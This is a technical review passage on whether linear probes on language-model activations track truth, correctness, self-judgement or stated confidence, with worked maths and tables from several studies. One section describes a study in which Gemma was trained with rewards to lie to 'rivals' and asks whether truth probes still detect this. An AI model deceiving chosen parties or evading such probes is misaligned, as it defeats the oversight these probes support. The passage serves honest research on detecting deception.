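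Comparing answers to the same question isn't the right test for every target. A probe that uses only activations from the question can't rank the answers, because both have the same activation. A model might also represent quite accurately that it has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly without representing which of its two candidate answers is right, so its uncertainty is the same for both. Ranking answers to the same question correctly is strong evidence that a probe tracks more than difficulty, but failing to do so doesn't show that the probe misses the model's uncertainty about the question.

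### What the remaining signal tracks

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, suspected that artificial test sentences had made probes look better than they are. They first repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and got nearly the same result, an average accuracy of 82.8% at the best layer of Llama 2 7B. But the false sentences in that experiment's dataset include "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a model would be unlikely to generate. Servedio and colleagues therefore built false sentences from wrong values to which the model assigned a relatively high probability. They also left out facts that the model seemed not to have learned.

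The original probe was 74.5% accurate on these sentences, and a probe trained on the new kind of sentence reached 76.9%. The model often assigned higher probability to the false sentences than to the true ones, so the probe was not simply measuring plausibility.

Accuracy was much lower on the model's own answers. Servedio and colleagues asked a model trivia questions ten times each and kept those it got right about half the time. Even probes trained on such answers were only 56–59% accurate, depending on the layer, on answers to questions from a new source. This design comes close to a comparison within one question, because all the questions are about equally difficult for the model. It also selects the facts on which the model's answers are least consistent, where the model may contain little more information for a probe to find. The low accuracy is therefore weak evidence against a representation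 of truth in general, but it shows that 83% accuracy on artificial sentences is a poor guide to how well a probe will detect a model's own mistakes.

Another possibility is that the probes detect recall. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang and colleagues sorted wrong answers by how much they depended on what the model associates with the subject. They blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If the change was greater than the average for correct answers, they called the error *associated*, and otherwise *unassociated*. Saying Barack Obama was born in Chicago would probably be an associated error, because the city is strongly linked to him.

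Of the 8,787 wrong answers from LLaMA-3-8B, 1,406 were associated errors. The table shows AUROCs for three methods of distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers.

| Method | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views alone achieve most of the probe's performance on unassociated errors, which supports Cheang and colleagues' view that activations mainly reflect recall. The probe gave similar results on Mistral, 0.92 and 0.63. Training LLaMA to refuse had the same limitation. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions with such errors but only 28% of those with associated errors, close to the 29.5% it refused among questions it had answered correctly.

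Sorting the errors this way exaggerates the contrast, however. Every unassociated error depends less on the subject than the average correct answer does, so a probe for this dependence would separate these errors from correct answers fairly well by construction. The 0.69 for associated errors is clearly better than the two baselines, which might mean that the activations contain some information about truth. But associated errors all depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does, and some correct answers must fall below that average, so the probe might instead detect unusually strong dependence. Matching correct and wrong answers on how much they depend on the subject would distinguish between these explanations.

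A direction that tracks recall can still be a useful measure of how reliable an answer is, but it will fail on the confident mistakes that matter most. Cheang and colleagues found that associated errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular.

The signal also depends on wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements by adding typos, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or reordering their words to sound like Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They trained new probes on each altered set, so a drop in AUROC could not come from applying an old probe to unfamiliar data. They compared the AUROC with *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model.

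For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original sentences. The AUROC fell as perplexity rose, in all four model families and on all four datasets. The decline was about four times as steep on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, as on Azaria and Mitchell's sentences. The decline persisted when the researchers kept only the MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is shallow and tied to the phrasing they met in training.

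A less dramatic explanation is that the model understands garbled sentences less well, and cannot represent the truth of a sentence it has misread. The accuracy of the model's own true-or-false judgements fell even more steeply than that of the probes, which suggests that the model could no longer determine whether the sentences were true. On either explanation, the probes do not find a truth signal that stays the same however a fact is worded. A researcher who tests only well-formed sentences will overestimate how often the signal is available.

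### Comparing a model with its peers

If a probe mostly detects difficulty or familiarity, it should work about as well with another model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They gave each question to all three models, recorded activations at the question's last token, and trained probes to predict whether one model, say Llama, would answer correctly. One probe used Llama's own activations, and the others used activations from Qwen, Gemma or a model built to represent the meaning of texts.

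A probe on Gemma's activations is a more demanding baseline than word counts because it can pick up how famous a name is. Since it trains on Llama's results, it can also learn that Llama is better at cinema questions than sport questions. It should lack only information about what happens inside Llama on a particular question.

On the full test sets, a model's own activations were not consistently better than other models' activations at predicting its success. Gemma's activations predicted its own success on factual questions slightly better than the other models' did, but they were also the best outside predictor of the other models' success. This suggests that Gemma represents the questions better. For mathematics, a model's own activations gave no advantage.

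The models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. Whatever predicts Gemma's success will therefore usually predict Llama's too, which could hide a real difference. So Ashuach and colleagues also scored the probes on just the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because the two models' results are exact opposites there, and an outside probe could have learned to reverse its predictions.

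On these disagreements, a model's own activations were better in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets, but the advantage was small. With a larger model, Qwen3 32B, added as another source of activations, the advantage averaged over layers was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC and was no longer statistically significant in two of the nine cases. At the best layer, it was 0.030 to 0.081. The reported margins imply that even at the best layer, a model's own probe reaches an AUROC of only about 0.53 to 0.59 on the questions that distinguish one model from another, which is barely better than chance.

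Part of the advantage comes from a handicap on the outside probe. Gemma's activations may contain information about whether Gemma will succeed. This information helps predict Llama's success on most questions, but it misleads the probe on questions where the two models' results differ, because there Gemma succeeds exactly when Llama fails. The handicap presumably arises only if Gemma's activations contain information about Gemma in particular, so the result still supports the existence of private information. However, the gap combines the effects of Llama's information about itself and Gemma's information about itself.

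Other details make the small difference more believable. It is close to zero in the early layers and becomes reliable about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network. This fits fact retrieval, which takes several layers, better than an effect of the question's wording, which should appear sooner. The difference is also absent in mathematics, even on disagreements, and on one of the two mathematics datasets the outside probes did better at most layers. This makes sense if the private information concerns stored facts, which differ between models, since the difficulty of a calculation depends mostly on the problem.

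These experiments used activations from before the answer, so they may miss information that appears once the model has produced one. Kazei's results for Llama 3.2 3B also suggest that some models may hold more private information than others, but he compared his probes with text features, not with another model's activations. There is reasonable evidence so far that models hold private information about factual answers, but most of the usual AUROC of about 0.8 seems to come from other sources. The private information could also be the model's own assessment of its answer rather than whether the answer is correct, since the two usually agree.

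## Testing on cases where the possible readings disagree

If the model's judgement of its answers matches the answer key on every training example, a probe gets the same score whether it is tested against correctness or self-judgement. This is aliasing again, and more examples from the same source can't resolve it because they only make that score more precise. Even if the two labels disagree on 2% of examples, a probe can predict the wrong one every time and still be 98% accurate on the right one.

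Aliasing of this kind can arise from a sensible choice of training data. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) asked two models whether programs were correct. One of their methods searches for a small set of directions that controls the model's "Yes" or "No", and they fitted it only on programs that the model had judged accurately. In that set every working program gets a "Yes" and every faulty one a "No", so the labels for the program's correctness and the model's verdict are identical. They reasonably treat the directions as representing the verdict, because they chose directions that change the verdict when copied from one program's activations to another's, but the labels alone would fit correctness just as well. Separating the two would require programs that the model misjudged, which this training set leaves out.

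### A search for truth without labels

This problem arose early with Contrast-Consistent Search, which trains a probe on statements and their negations. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find what a model knows without relying on human labels or the model's outputs. They built the pairs by adding "Yes" to one copy of a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and "No" to the other. The training objective rewards confident probabilities that add up to 1 across each pair, and they expected few features other than truth to satisfy it. To remove the effect of the final word, they subtracted the average activation of the "Yes" copies from each "Yes" copy's activation, and did the same for "No".

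Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models' outputs less truthful by starting the prompt with questions paired with wrong answers. This had little effect on most models. In UnifiedQA, where it worked, the accuracy of the outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is good evidence that the probe did not simply follow the output, but it could still have been tracking some other property that coincides with truth.

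Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the training objective does not single out truth at all. Take any yes–no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, and let *h* be 1 if the question has the property and 0 otherwise. A probe that outputs *h* for the "Yes" copy and 1 − *h* for the "No" copy has a loss of

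$$\big(1 - h - (1-h)\big)^2 + \min(h,\,1-h)^2 = 0$$

This probe sorts questions by their number of words, yet no probe can achieve a lower loss. According to a second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected loss, any probe can be turned into one that makes arbitrary classifications with the same loss. Neither theorem implies that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe could make those classifications. Which probe training finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

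Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed", at random, to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes were supposed to learn whether a review was positive. With the extra words, their accuracy in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, fell to 50%. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

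In a more natural version, the prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her randomly chosen opinion of whether the review was positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Probes trained with labels still worked well, so the information about the reviews was still present.

These probes may not have detected an opinion, either. Each prompt ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". If Alice has said "positive", the first ending repeats her word and the second doesn't, so, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe that only detects repetition would also have a very low loss. A prompt in which Alice calls the film "wonderful" or "dreadful" would be a conflict case for these two readings. In another experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question, but in earlier examples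 she answered wrongly whenever the topic was a company. Almost half of the probes predicted the answer she would give, which makes repetition a less likely explanation there.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the method by grouping similar pairs and normalising each group separately, which should remove a distraction like Banana. But other methods have the same problem. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues found that most methods they tried on political statements followed the speaker's leaning even when prompted for factual accuracy. Such distractions lowered performance even for a probe trained with labels on an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers. Methods can also fail in the opposite way, by missing the intended reading. *Unsupervised Elicitation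 of Language Models* (2025) defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and a label-free method did no better than guessing.

Correctness labels on the task would rule out Banana and Shed, because those words are unrelated to whether the answer is right, but the labels can't rule out a property that usually agrees with correctness. The model's own judgement of its answer is an obvious candidate for such a property.

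### Correct answers that the model rejects

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separated correctness from self-judgement in four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some questions were mathematics problems, and the others asked who played a certain character in a film. Lu sampled eight answers to each question, kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and picked one of each. Lu took the activations from the last token of each answer.

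In a separate prompt, Lu then asked the model whether it believed its answer was correct. A probability of "Yes" of at least 0.7 counted as accepting the answer, and one of at most 0.3 as rejecting it. If either answer to a question fell in between, Lu dropped both. This gives four groups:

| | Model accepts the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A | B |
| Wrong | C | D |

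B and C are the conflict cases. A direction that tracks correctness should score B above C, and a direction that tracks self-judgement should score C above B. Lu computed three directions from the average activations of the groups:

$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{mix}} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_A - \boldsymbol{\mu}_D$$

$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{self}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\boldsymbol{\mu}_A - \boldsymbol{\mu}_B) + (\boldsymbol{\mu}_C - \boldsymbol{\mu}_D)\big]$$

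$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\boldsymbol{\mu}_A - \boldsymbol{\mu}_C) + (\boldsymbol{\mu}_B - \boldsymbol{\mu}_D)\big]$$

The self-judgement direction compares accepted with rejected answers, weighting correct and wrong ones equally. The correctness direction compares correct with wrong answers, weighting accepted and rejected ones equally. The mixed direction is exactly the sum of these two, and it uses only answers on which the two labels agree, which are those accepted and correct or rejected and wrong.

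Most researchers have no self-judgement labels and would subtract the average of all wrong answers from the average of all correct ones. Lu tried this too, computing the direction on one subject and testing it on conflict cases from the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the direction tended to score wrong answers that the model accepted above correct answers that it rejected, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874. A direction built only from correctness labels therefore followed self-judgement when self-judgement and correctness disagreed.

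The balanced directions gave a similar result. The table shows how well each direction ranked conflict cases from the other subject by the property it was built for, averaged over the layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth.

| Model | Built on → tested on | Self-judgement direction | Correctness direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths → films | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → maths | 0.670 | 0.368 |
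| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths → films | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → maths | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths → films | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → maths | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths → films | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films → maths | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The self-judgement direction ranged from 0.572 to 0.928, and the correctness direction from 0.167 to 0.441. Every value except 0.441 differs from 0.5 by more than sampling error.

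In the conflict cases, the model rejected every correct answer. An AUROC of 0.167 for correctness is therefore equivalent to an AUROC of 0.833 for self-judgement, which is higher than seven of the eight values in the self-judgement column. The correctness directions thus transfer quite well to these cases as detectors of the model's self-judgement, though not of correctness.

The reversal also occurs within a single subject. When Lu tested the correctness direction on new questions from the same subject, it scored above chance only for Llama on mathematics (0.693). The other seven scores were between 0.219 and 0.483. Lu also applied both directions to ready-made answers from MMLU and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. In all 16 tests, the self-judgement direction scored above 0.5 (0.544 to 0.823) and the correctness direction scored below 0.5 (0.206 to 0.487).

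Several simpler explanations don't account for this. To control for the question's difficulty, Lu computed both directions from differences between answers to the same question, and the self-judgement direction kept its advantage in all eight transfers between mathematics and films. It also did so after Lu removed what the answer's probability and length could predict, and after Lu matched the conflict cases on length. Shuffled labels and random directions produced no advantage this large.

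The directions might also have tracked how ready the models were to write "Yes". To check this, Lu had the models judge the benchmark answers with the letters X and Y, swapping which letter meant "correct". The advantage remained in all 16 tests, though for OLMo on MMLU it was based on only four correct answers that the model rejected.

### Why a correctness direction can run backwards

An AUROC of 0.167 might suggest that the model has no representation of correctness, or has one upside down. Lu's own description of the activations allows for something less strange. Let *o* be 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let *s* be 1 if the model accepts the answer and −1 if it rejects it. Correctness shifts the activation along **v** with strength *a*, and self-judgement shifts it along **w** with strength *b*. Leaving out noise and an interaction term that cancels later,

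$$\mathbf{x} = a\,o\,\mathbf{v} + b\,s\,\mathbf{w}$$

Putting the four group averages into the formula for the correctness direction gives 2*a***v**, so the balancing has worked and self-judgement has dropped out. The difference between the conflict groups is

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_B - \boldsymbol{\mu}_C = 2a\mathbf{v} - 2b\mathbf{w}$$

and B's lead over C along the correctness direction is therefore

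$$2a\mathbf{v}\cdot(2a\mathbf{v} - 2b\mathbf{w}) = 4a^2|\mathbf{v}|^2 - 4ab\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{w})$$

B gains the first term because its answers are correct and loses the second because the model rejected them. The second term is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. For example, if the directions have length one and the cosine between them is 0.5, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the lead is 4 − 6 = −2, so the wrong answers score higher.

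With these numbers, the average scores along the correctness direction are:

| | Model accepts the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | −1 |
| Wrong | 1 | −5 |

In each column the correct answers score 4 points higher than the wrong ones, so the direction contains information about correctness. The conflict cases come out in the wrong order because acceptance adds 6 points, more than the 4 that correctness adds. Removing the part of **v** that lies along **w** gives both groups of correct answers a score of 1.5 and both groups of wrong answers a score of −1.5, which puts the conflict cases in the right order.

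In Lu's regression on all four groups, which compared only answers to the same question, scores along the correctness direction rose with correctness in all eight transfers (coefficients of 0.098 to 0.226), but they rose more with self-judgement (0.347 to 0.685). A reversed AUROC on conflict cases can therefore occur even when both properties are present in the activations, because they overlap.

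Some of the overlap may come from how Lu measured self-judgement. An answer that the model accepts with a probability of 0.75 counts the same as one it accepts with 0.99. If correct answers in group A tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones in group C, then the difference between the groups includes some self-judgement. Matching the groups on probability would show how much. In the transfers between subjects, the correctness direction for films might also differ from the one for mathematics, but that can't explain the reversals within a subject.

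The sample is also unusual because it contains only questions that the model answered both correctly and wrongly, and for which it judged both answers confidently. For OLMo, only 362 of the 1,584 mathematics questions with both a right and a wrong answer passed the confidence filter. A model's activations may contain the least information about the truth when it answers inconsistently, as in the trivia experiment by Servedio and colleagues. The judgements were also poor. In the final sample, Llama rejected 1,853 of its 2,780 correct answers about films, which could partly reflect a tendency to reply "No".

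Lu doesn't estimate how common conflict cases are in ordinary use, and accepts that self-judgement may reflect familiarity, fluency or a readiness to stand by an answer. The experiment gives good reason not to rely on an ordinary correctness probe to catch a model's confident mistakes, but little reason to think that models lack any representation of correctness.

### Truth and the prescribed answer

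Lu could not control the models' self-judgements. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the experimenter sets both labels. The prompt states that an access flag is 0 or 1, and then someone who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with a letter, and each prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1, so no letter always stands for the same value.

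| Flag | Who asks | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ally | 1 |
| 0 | Ally | 0 |
| 1 | Rival | 0 |
| 0 | Rival | 1 |

Suppose a researcher wants to detect lies but has no labelled examples of them, so she trains a truth probe on conversations with allies. In all of these, the truth and the prescribed answer are the same. With rivals they are always opposite, so a probe that ranks the flags correctly in a share *p* of pairs ranks the prescribed answers correctly in the remaining 1 − *p*:

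$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1$$

This follows from the labels, regardless of what the activations contain. The same rule applies to Lu's conflict cases, with self-judgement in place of the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B on the game until it lied to every rival. At the last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs. This means that the probe ranked the prescribed answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994, so the low score for truth does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for truth on the same test activations.

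The new probe can't have worked by taking a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and who was asking. The flag is 1 for "ally, 1" and "rival, 0", so the probe would have to score both of these higher than "ally, 0" and "rival, 1". In any weighted sum, the scores of the first pair add up to the same total as those of the second, so this is impossible. The activations must contain something more, such as the flag itself.

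The comparison favours the new probe because it had about 700 training examples instead of 350, including rivals labelled with the true flag. Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers of training examples, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. A researcher monitoring a model that has never been caught lying wouldn't have rivals labelled this way.

Aliasing makes a reversal possible but doesn't guarantee one. Versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B had learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the flag, and in these models probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth, respectively. Even in the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, probes trained on allies ranked the flag correctly in the middle layers and reversed only later. In the run that Jayabahu describes most fully, the reversal came at around layer 26 of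 42. Its position is another reason to be wary of late layers.

The biggest limitation is that the prompt states the flag's value, so a probe that scores 1.000 may just be reading a copy of that value, which is weak evidence of what the model believes. Jayabahu therefore made a version where the model has to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma, a probe trained on both allies and rivals stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated flag was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe wasn't just reading a copied token.

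But the models played this version less reliably. In one run, Gemma lied to rivals 54.5% of the time and gave allies the right answer 73.3% of the time, and the lowest AUROC of the probe trained on allies was 0.374. The most striking pattern, in which a model lies consistently and the truth probe's AUROC is near zero, has so far appeared only for facts provided in the prompt. The results also don't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. When Jayabahu steered the consistently lying Gemma along the new probe's direction, at most 2 in 1,000 of its answers became truthful.

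### Keeping a probe fixed or training it again

Comparisons between prompts or versions of a model can also depend on whether the researcher trains a new probe for each condition or uses one probe throughout. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B fifteen differently worded instructions about rivals and trained a new probe on allies for each wording. The AUROCs for truth on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation. But a single probe, trained on allies under one wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other fourteen.

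For one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both had correctly classified every held-out conversation with an ally, so the usual validation gave no reason to prefer either. The new probe scored low because of the direction that training happened to produce, not because the activations had lost information.

Frozen probes can also mislead. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on the stated flag to the version with the queues, one fell to 0.282 on a model where newly trained probes reached 1.000. A frozen probe tests whether the same direction still works under new conditions, while a retrained probe tests whether any direction learned from the new training data works. A researcher who reports only one of these results can't tell a change in the model from a change in the probe.

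### Building conflict cases for an uncertainty direction

To apply this to uncertainty, suppose the target is again how likely the model's answer is to be right, and the rival reading is hedging. The researcher can proceed as follows:

1. **Record the labels separately.** She estimates accuracy from repeated samples, with no instruction about wording, and notes whether each answer hedges. She does the same for refusal, self-judgement and any other rival, and checks how often each label agrees with the target.
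2. **Collect natural conflict cases.** There should be plenty for hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge and 11.1% of right answers did.
3. **Create more by instruction.** She asks questions that the model usually gets right and questions that it usually gets wrong, each with an instruction to hedge and with an instruction to answer plainly. Both instructions then occur equally often with both kinds of question. She should also vary the hedging phrase, as Jayabahu varied the letters, so that the direction can't depend on the words "I think".
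4. **Check that the model complied in each of the four groups.** An overall rate can hide a failure. Jayabahu's models that gave every rival the same answer appeared to lie about half the time, simply because that answer was wrong half the time.
5. **Train on all four groups in equal numbers, freeze the probe, and test it on new questions and new hedging phrases.**

Natural cases can run out quickly if the labels nearly always agree. If they agree on a share *p* of the examples and she needs *n* conflict cases, she has to collect about

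$$N = \frac{n}{1-p}$$

examples. For 25 conflict cases that is 100 examples if the labels agree on 75% of them, and 2,500 if they agree on 99%. Jayabahu uses this formula to rule out hopeless designs and doesn't treat 25 cases as enough for a precise result. She also needs both kinds of conflict, hedged answers to questions the model gets right and plain answers to questions it gets wrong.

Lu's reversal shows why the AUROC on conflict cases is not enough by itself. She should also compare the two kinds of question while keeping the wording the same, among hedged answers and then among plain ones. If a high score indicates uncertainty, the possible results are:

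| Usually wrong above usually right, same wording | Usually wrong and plain above usually right and hedged | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Mainly the chance of being right |
| Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Both, with hedging stronger |
| About 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Hedging |
| About 0.5 | About 0.5 | Neither |

If the direction reflects both, she can estimate a hedging direction from the same four groups, remove it as in the example with **v** and **w**, and then repeat the test on new questions.

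After testing whether activations predict correctness with refusals left out, the researcher can train another probe to detect the refusals themselves. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* describes such a probe. In Llama 3.2 3B, whose activations still predicted correctness without the refusals, the refusal probe beat the best text baseline by 18.4 percentage points on PopQA and 25.4 on TriviaQA. The activations therefore contained signals of both correctness and refusal, and a probe trained on labels that count refusals as wrong answers could have used either.

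Self-judgement is harder to manipulate than hedging or refusal. An instruction to call every answer correct would change what the model writes but not necessarily how it evaluates the answer, and an instruction to play an overconfident character might do the same. To test this rival reading, researchers have to rely mostly on cases where the readings naturally disagree, as Lu did, even though these cases come from an unusual set of questions.

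## Telling stated confidence from evidence for the answer

Instructions can easily change how much confidence a model states, but they may not change how it evaluates its answer. A model told to sound sure might write "95%" about the rodeo question while giving "Texas" a calibrated probability of 0.40. Several research groups report finding separate directions for these two quantities, though how separate the directions look depends a good deal on how each group measured them.

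### Doubt in the wording and doubt about the answer

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define *verbal uncertainty* as the doubt that an answer conveys to a listener. For a proposition *P*, an answer *U* and a question *C*,

$$\text{VU} = 1 - \Pr(P \mid U, C)$$

where the probability is the listener's. If a listener would give the proposition 0.9 after hearing "Bournemouth" and 0.4 after "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth", the two answers score 0.1 and 0.6. In practice, another language model scores several sampled answers to each question, and the researchers average the scores.

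*Semantic uncertainty* is the model's own uncertainty about what to answer, whatever the wording. To estimate it, they sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups' probabilities $p_c$:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

"Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" belong to one group because they mean the same thing, so differences in wording no longer count as uncertainty. The entropy is 0.50 if eight of ten answers have one meaning and two have another, and 0 if all ten have the same meaning.

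A model that replies "I don't know" ten times also gets a semantic uncertainty of 0, even if it has no evidence for any answer. Ji and colleagues call this an artefact of the measure, and it probably explains part of the mismatch they report between verbal and semantic uncertainty. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the two was 0.59 on TriviaQA, where the model refused 5% of questions, and 0.05 on PopQA, where it refused 43%.

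The direction for verbal uncertainty is the difference between the mean activations, at the last token of the question, for questions whose answers express the most doubt and those whose answers express the least. Directions computed from three benchmarks were very similar from the middle layers on. But the scoring model treats refusals as highly uncertain, so the direction may partly represent refusal. The two sets of questions will also differ in difficulty, because verbal and semantic uncertainty are somewhat correlated.

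Ji and colleagues argue that confident wrong answers come from high semantic uncertainty combined with low verbal uncertainty. A classifier that used both measures detected wrong answers better than semantic uncertainty alone in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. This doesn't establish that the mismatch between the two measures matters, because Llama's wrong answers had a higher average verbal uncertainty than its correct ones (0.49 versus 0.17). The classifier may simply have treated high uncertainty on either measure as a sign of a wrong answer.

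They then steered along the direction to bring the wording closer to the semantic uncertainty. The table shows averages over the three benchmarks.

| Share of answers | Llama before | Llama after | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48.5% | 46.4% | 45.3% | 43.4% |
| Refused | 19.1% | 27.9% | 7.8% | 21.2% |
| Wrong | 32.4% | 25.7% | 46.9% | 35.4% |
| Wrong and confident | not separated | 22.3% | not separated | 29.1% |

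Confident wrong answers became much less common, mostly because the models refused more often. In Llama, refusals rose by 8.8 points, and only 3.4% of all answers were both wrong and hedged. Neither model gave more correct answers. The change in expression is useful, but it gives no reason to think that the steering changed the models' knowledge.

### What a contrast within one question removes

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared a direction for stated confidence with one for accuracy. They prompted the model for only an answer, for only its confidence that it could answer correctly, or for both in a joint prompt. They estimated the model's accuracy on each question by sampling 50 answers.

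To build a steering direction, the researchers asked each question under eleven framings that called for different levels of confidence. For each question that produced at least one rating above 75% and one below 25%, they subtracted the average activation for the low ratings from the average for the high ones. They then averaged these differences over questions.

Suppose that the activation for question *q* under framing *k* is a baseline plus one part that depends on the question and another that depends on the framing:

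$$\mathbf{x}_{q,k} = \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{t}_q + \mathbf{f}_k$$

Within one question, $\mathbf{t}_q$ cancels, which leaves

$$\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{high}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{low}} = \bar{\mathbf{f}}_{\text{high}} - \bar{\mathbf{f}}_{\text{low}}$$

The subtraction therefore controls for topic and difficulty, as Miao and Ungar intended. They write that it also controls for the framing of the prompt, but the framing is what remains after the subtraction. Because $\mathbf{t}_q$ includes whatever information the model has about the question, the subtraction also removes most of the epistemic state.

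Steering with what is left works well for changing the stated confidence. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B's average confidence was 45% without steering, 18% with the strongest downward steering and 86% with the strongest upward steering. The model was only rating its confidence, not answering the problems, so the experiment shows that steering can control the reported number, but it can't show how the model arrives at that number when nobody tells it how sure to sound.

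### Why a cosine near zero is weak evidence

Miao and Ungar trained two linear probes, one for accuracy and one for stated confidence, using ridge regression, which penalises large weights. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained 55% of the variance on test questions and the stated-confidence probe explained 85%. The cosine between the two sets of weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer. They infer that the model likely represents its chance of being right and its stated confidence in separate subspaces.

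A small cosine is the default, since random directions are nearly at right angles in Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584 dimensions. Fitted weights are also very noisy, so two probes for the same property can point in quite different directions. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) reports several distinct directions that each predict whether an answer is correct. If correctness alone has several directions, a low cosine between one of them and a confidence direction is weaker evidence that the model represents the two separately.

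There is also a more basic problem. Probe weights are a recipe for computing a score, and two very different recipes can compute almost the same thing. What matters is how the scores correlate:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbf{w}_1^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_2}{\sqrt{(\mathbf{w}_1^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_1)(\mathbf{w}_2^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_2)}}$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the entries of the activation vary together. Suppose two entries each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, because both partly copy the same internal state. A probe that reads only the first entry has weights (1, 0), and one that reads only the second has (0, 1). The cosine between these weight vectors is 0, but the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.8.

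To test for separation, a researcher could train two accuracy probes on different halves of the questions and measure the cosine between them. If that cosine is only 0.1, then a cosine of 0.04 between the accuracy and confidence probes isn't strong evidence of separation. The researcher could also run the accuracy and confidence probes on the same activations, correlate their scores, and check how well the accuracy probe predicts stated confidence.

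Miao and Ungar's other measurements suggest some overlap. When they computed directions from differences in means instead of probe weights, the cosine between the accuracy and stated-confidence directions reached +0.26 at layer 21 under the prompt that asks only for confidence. Under the joint prompt, it was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and conclude that solving a problem disrupts the model's representation of confidence.

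But the activations came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so whatever causes the reversal is already present once the model has read the request. The framings may cause it by affecting both measures. If the framings that produce high ratings also make answers slightly worse, the high-confidence and low-accuracy groups will share many prompts, which will make the two directions point in opposite ways. Computing the accuracy direction within a single framing would test this.

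### Stated confidence and the decision to stand by an answer

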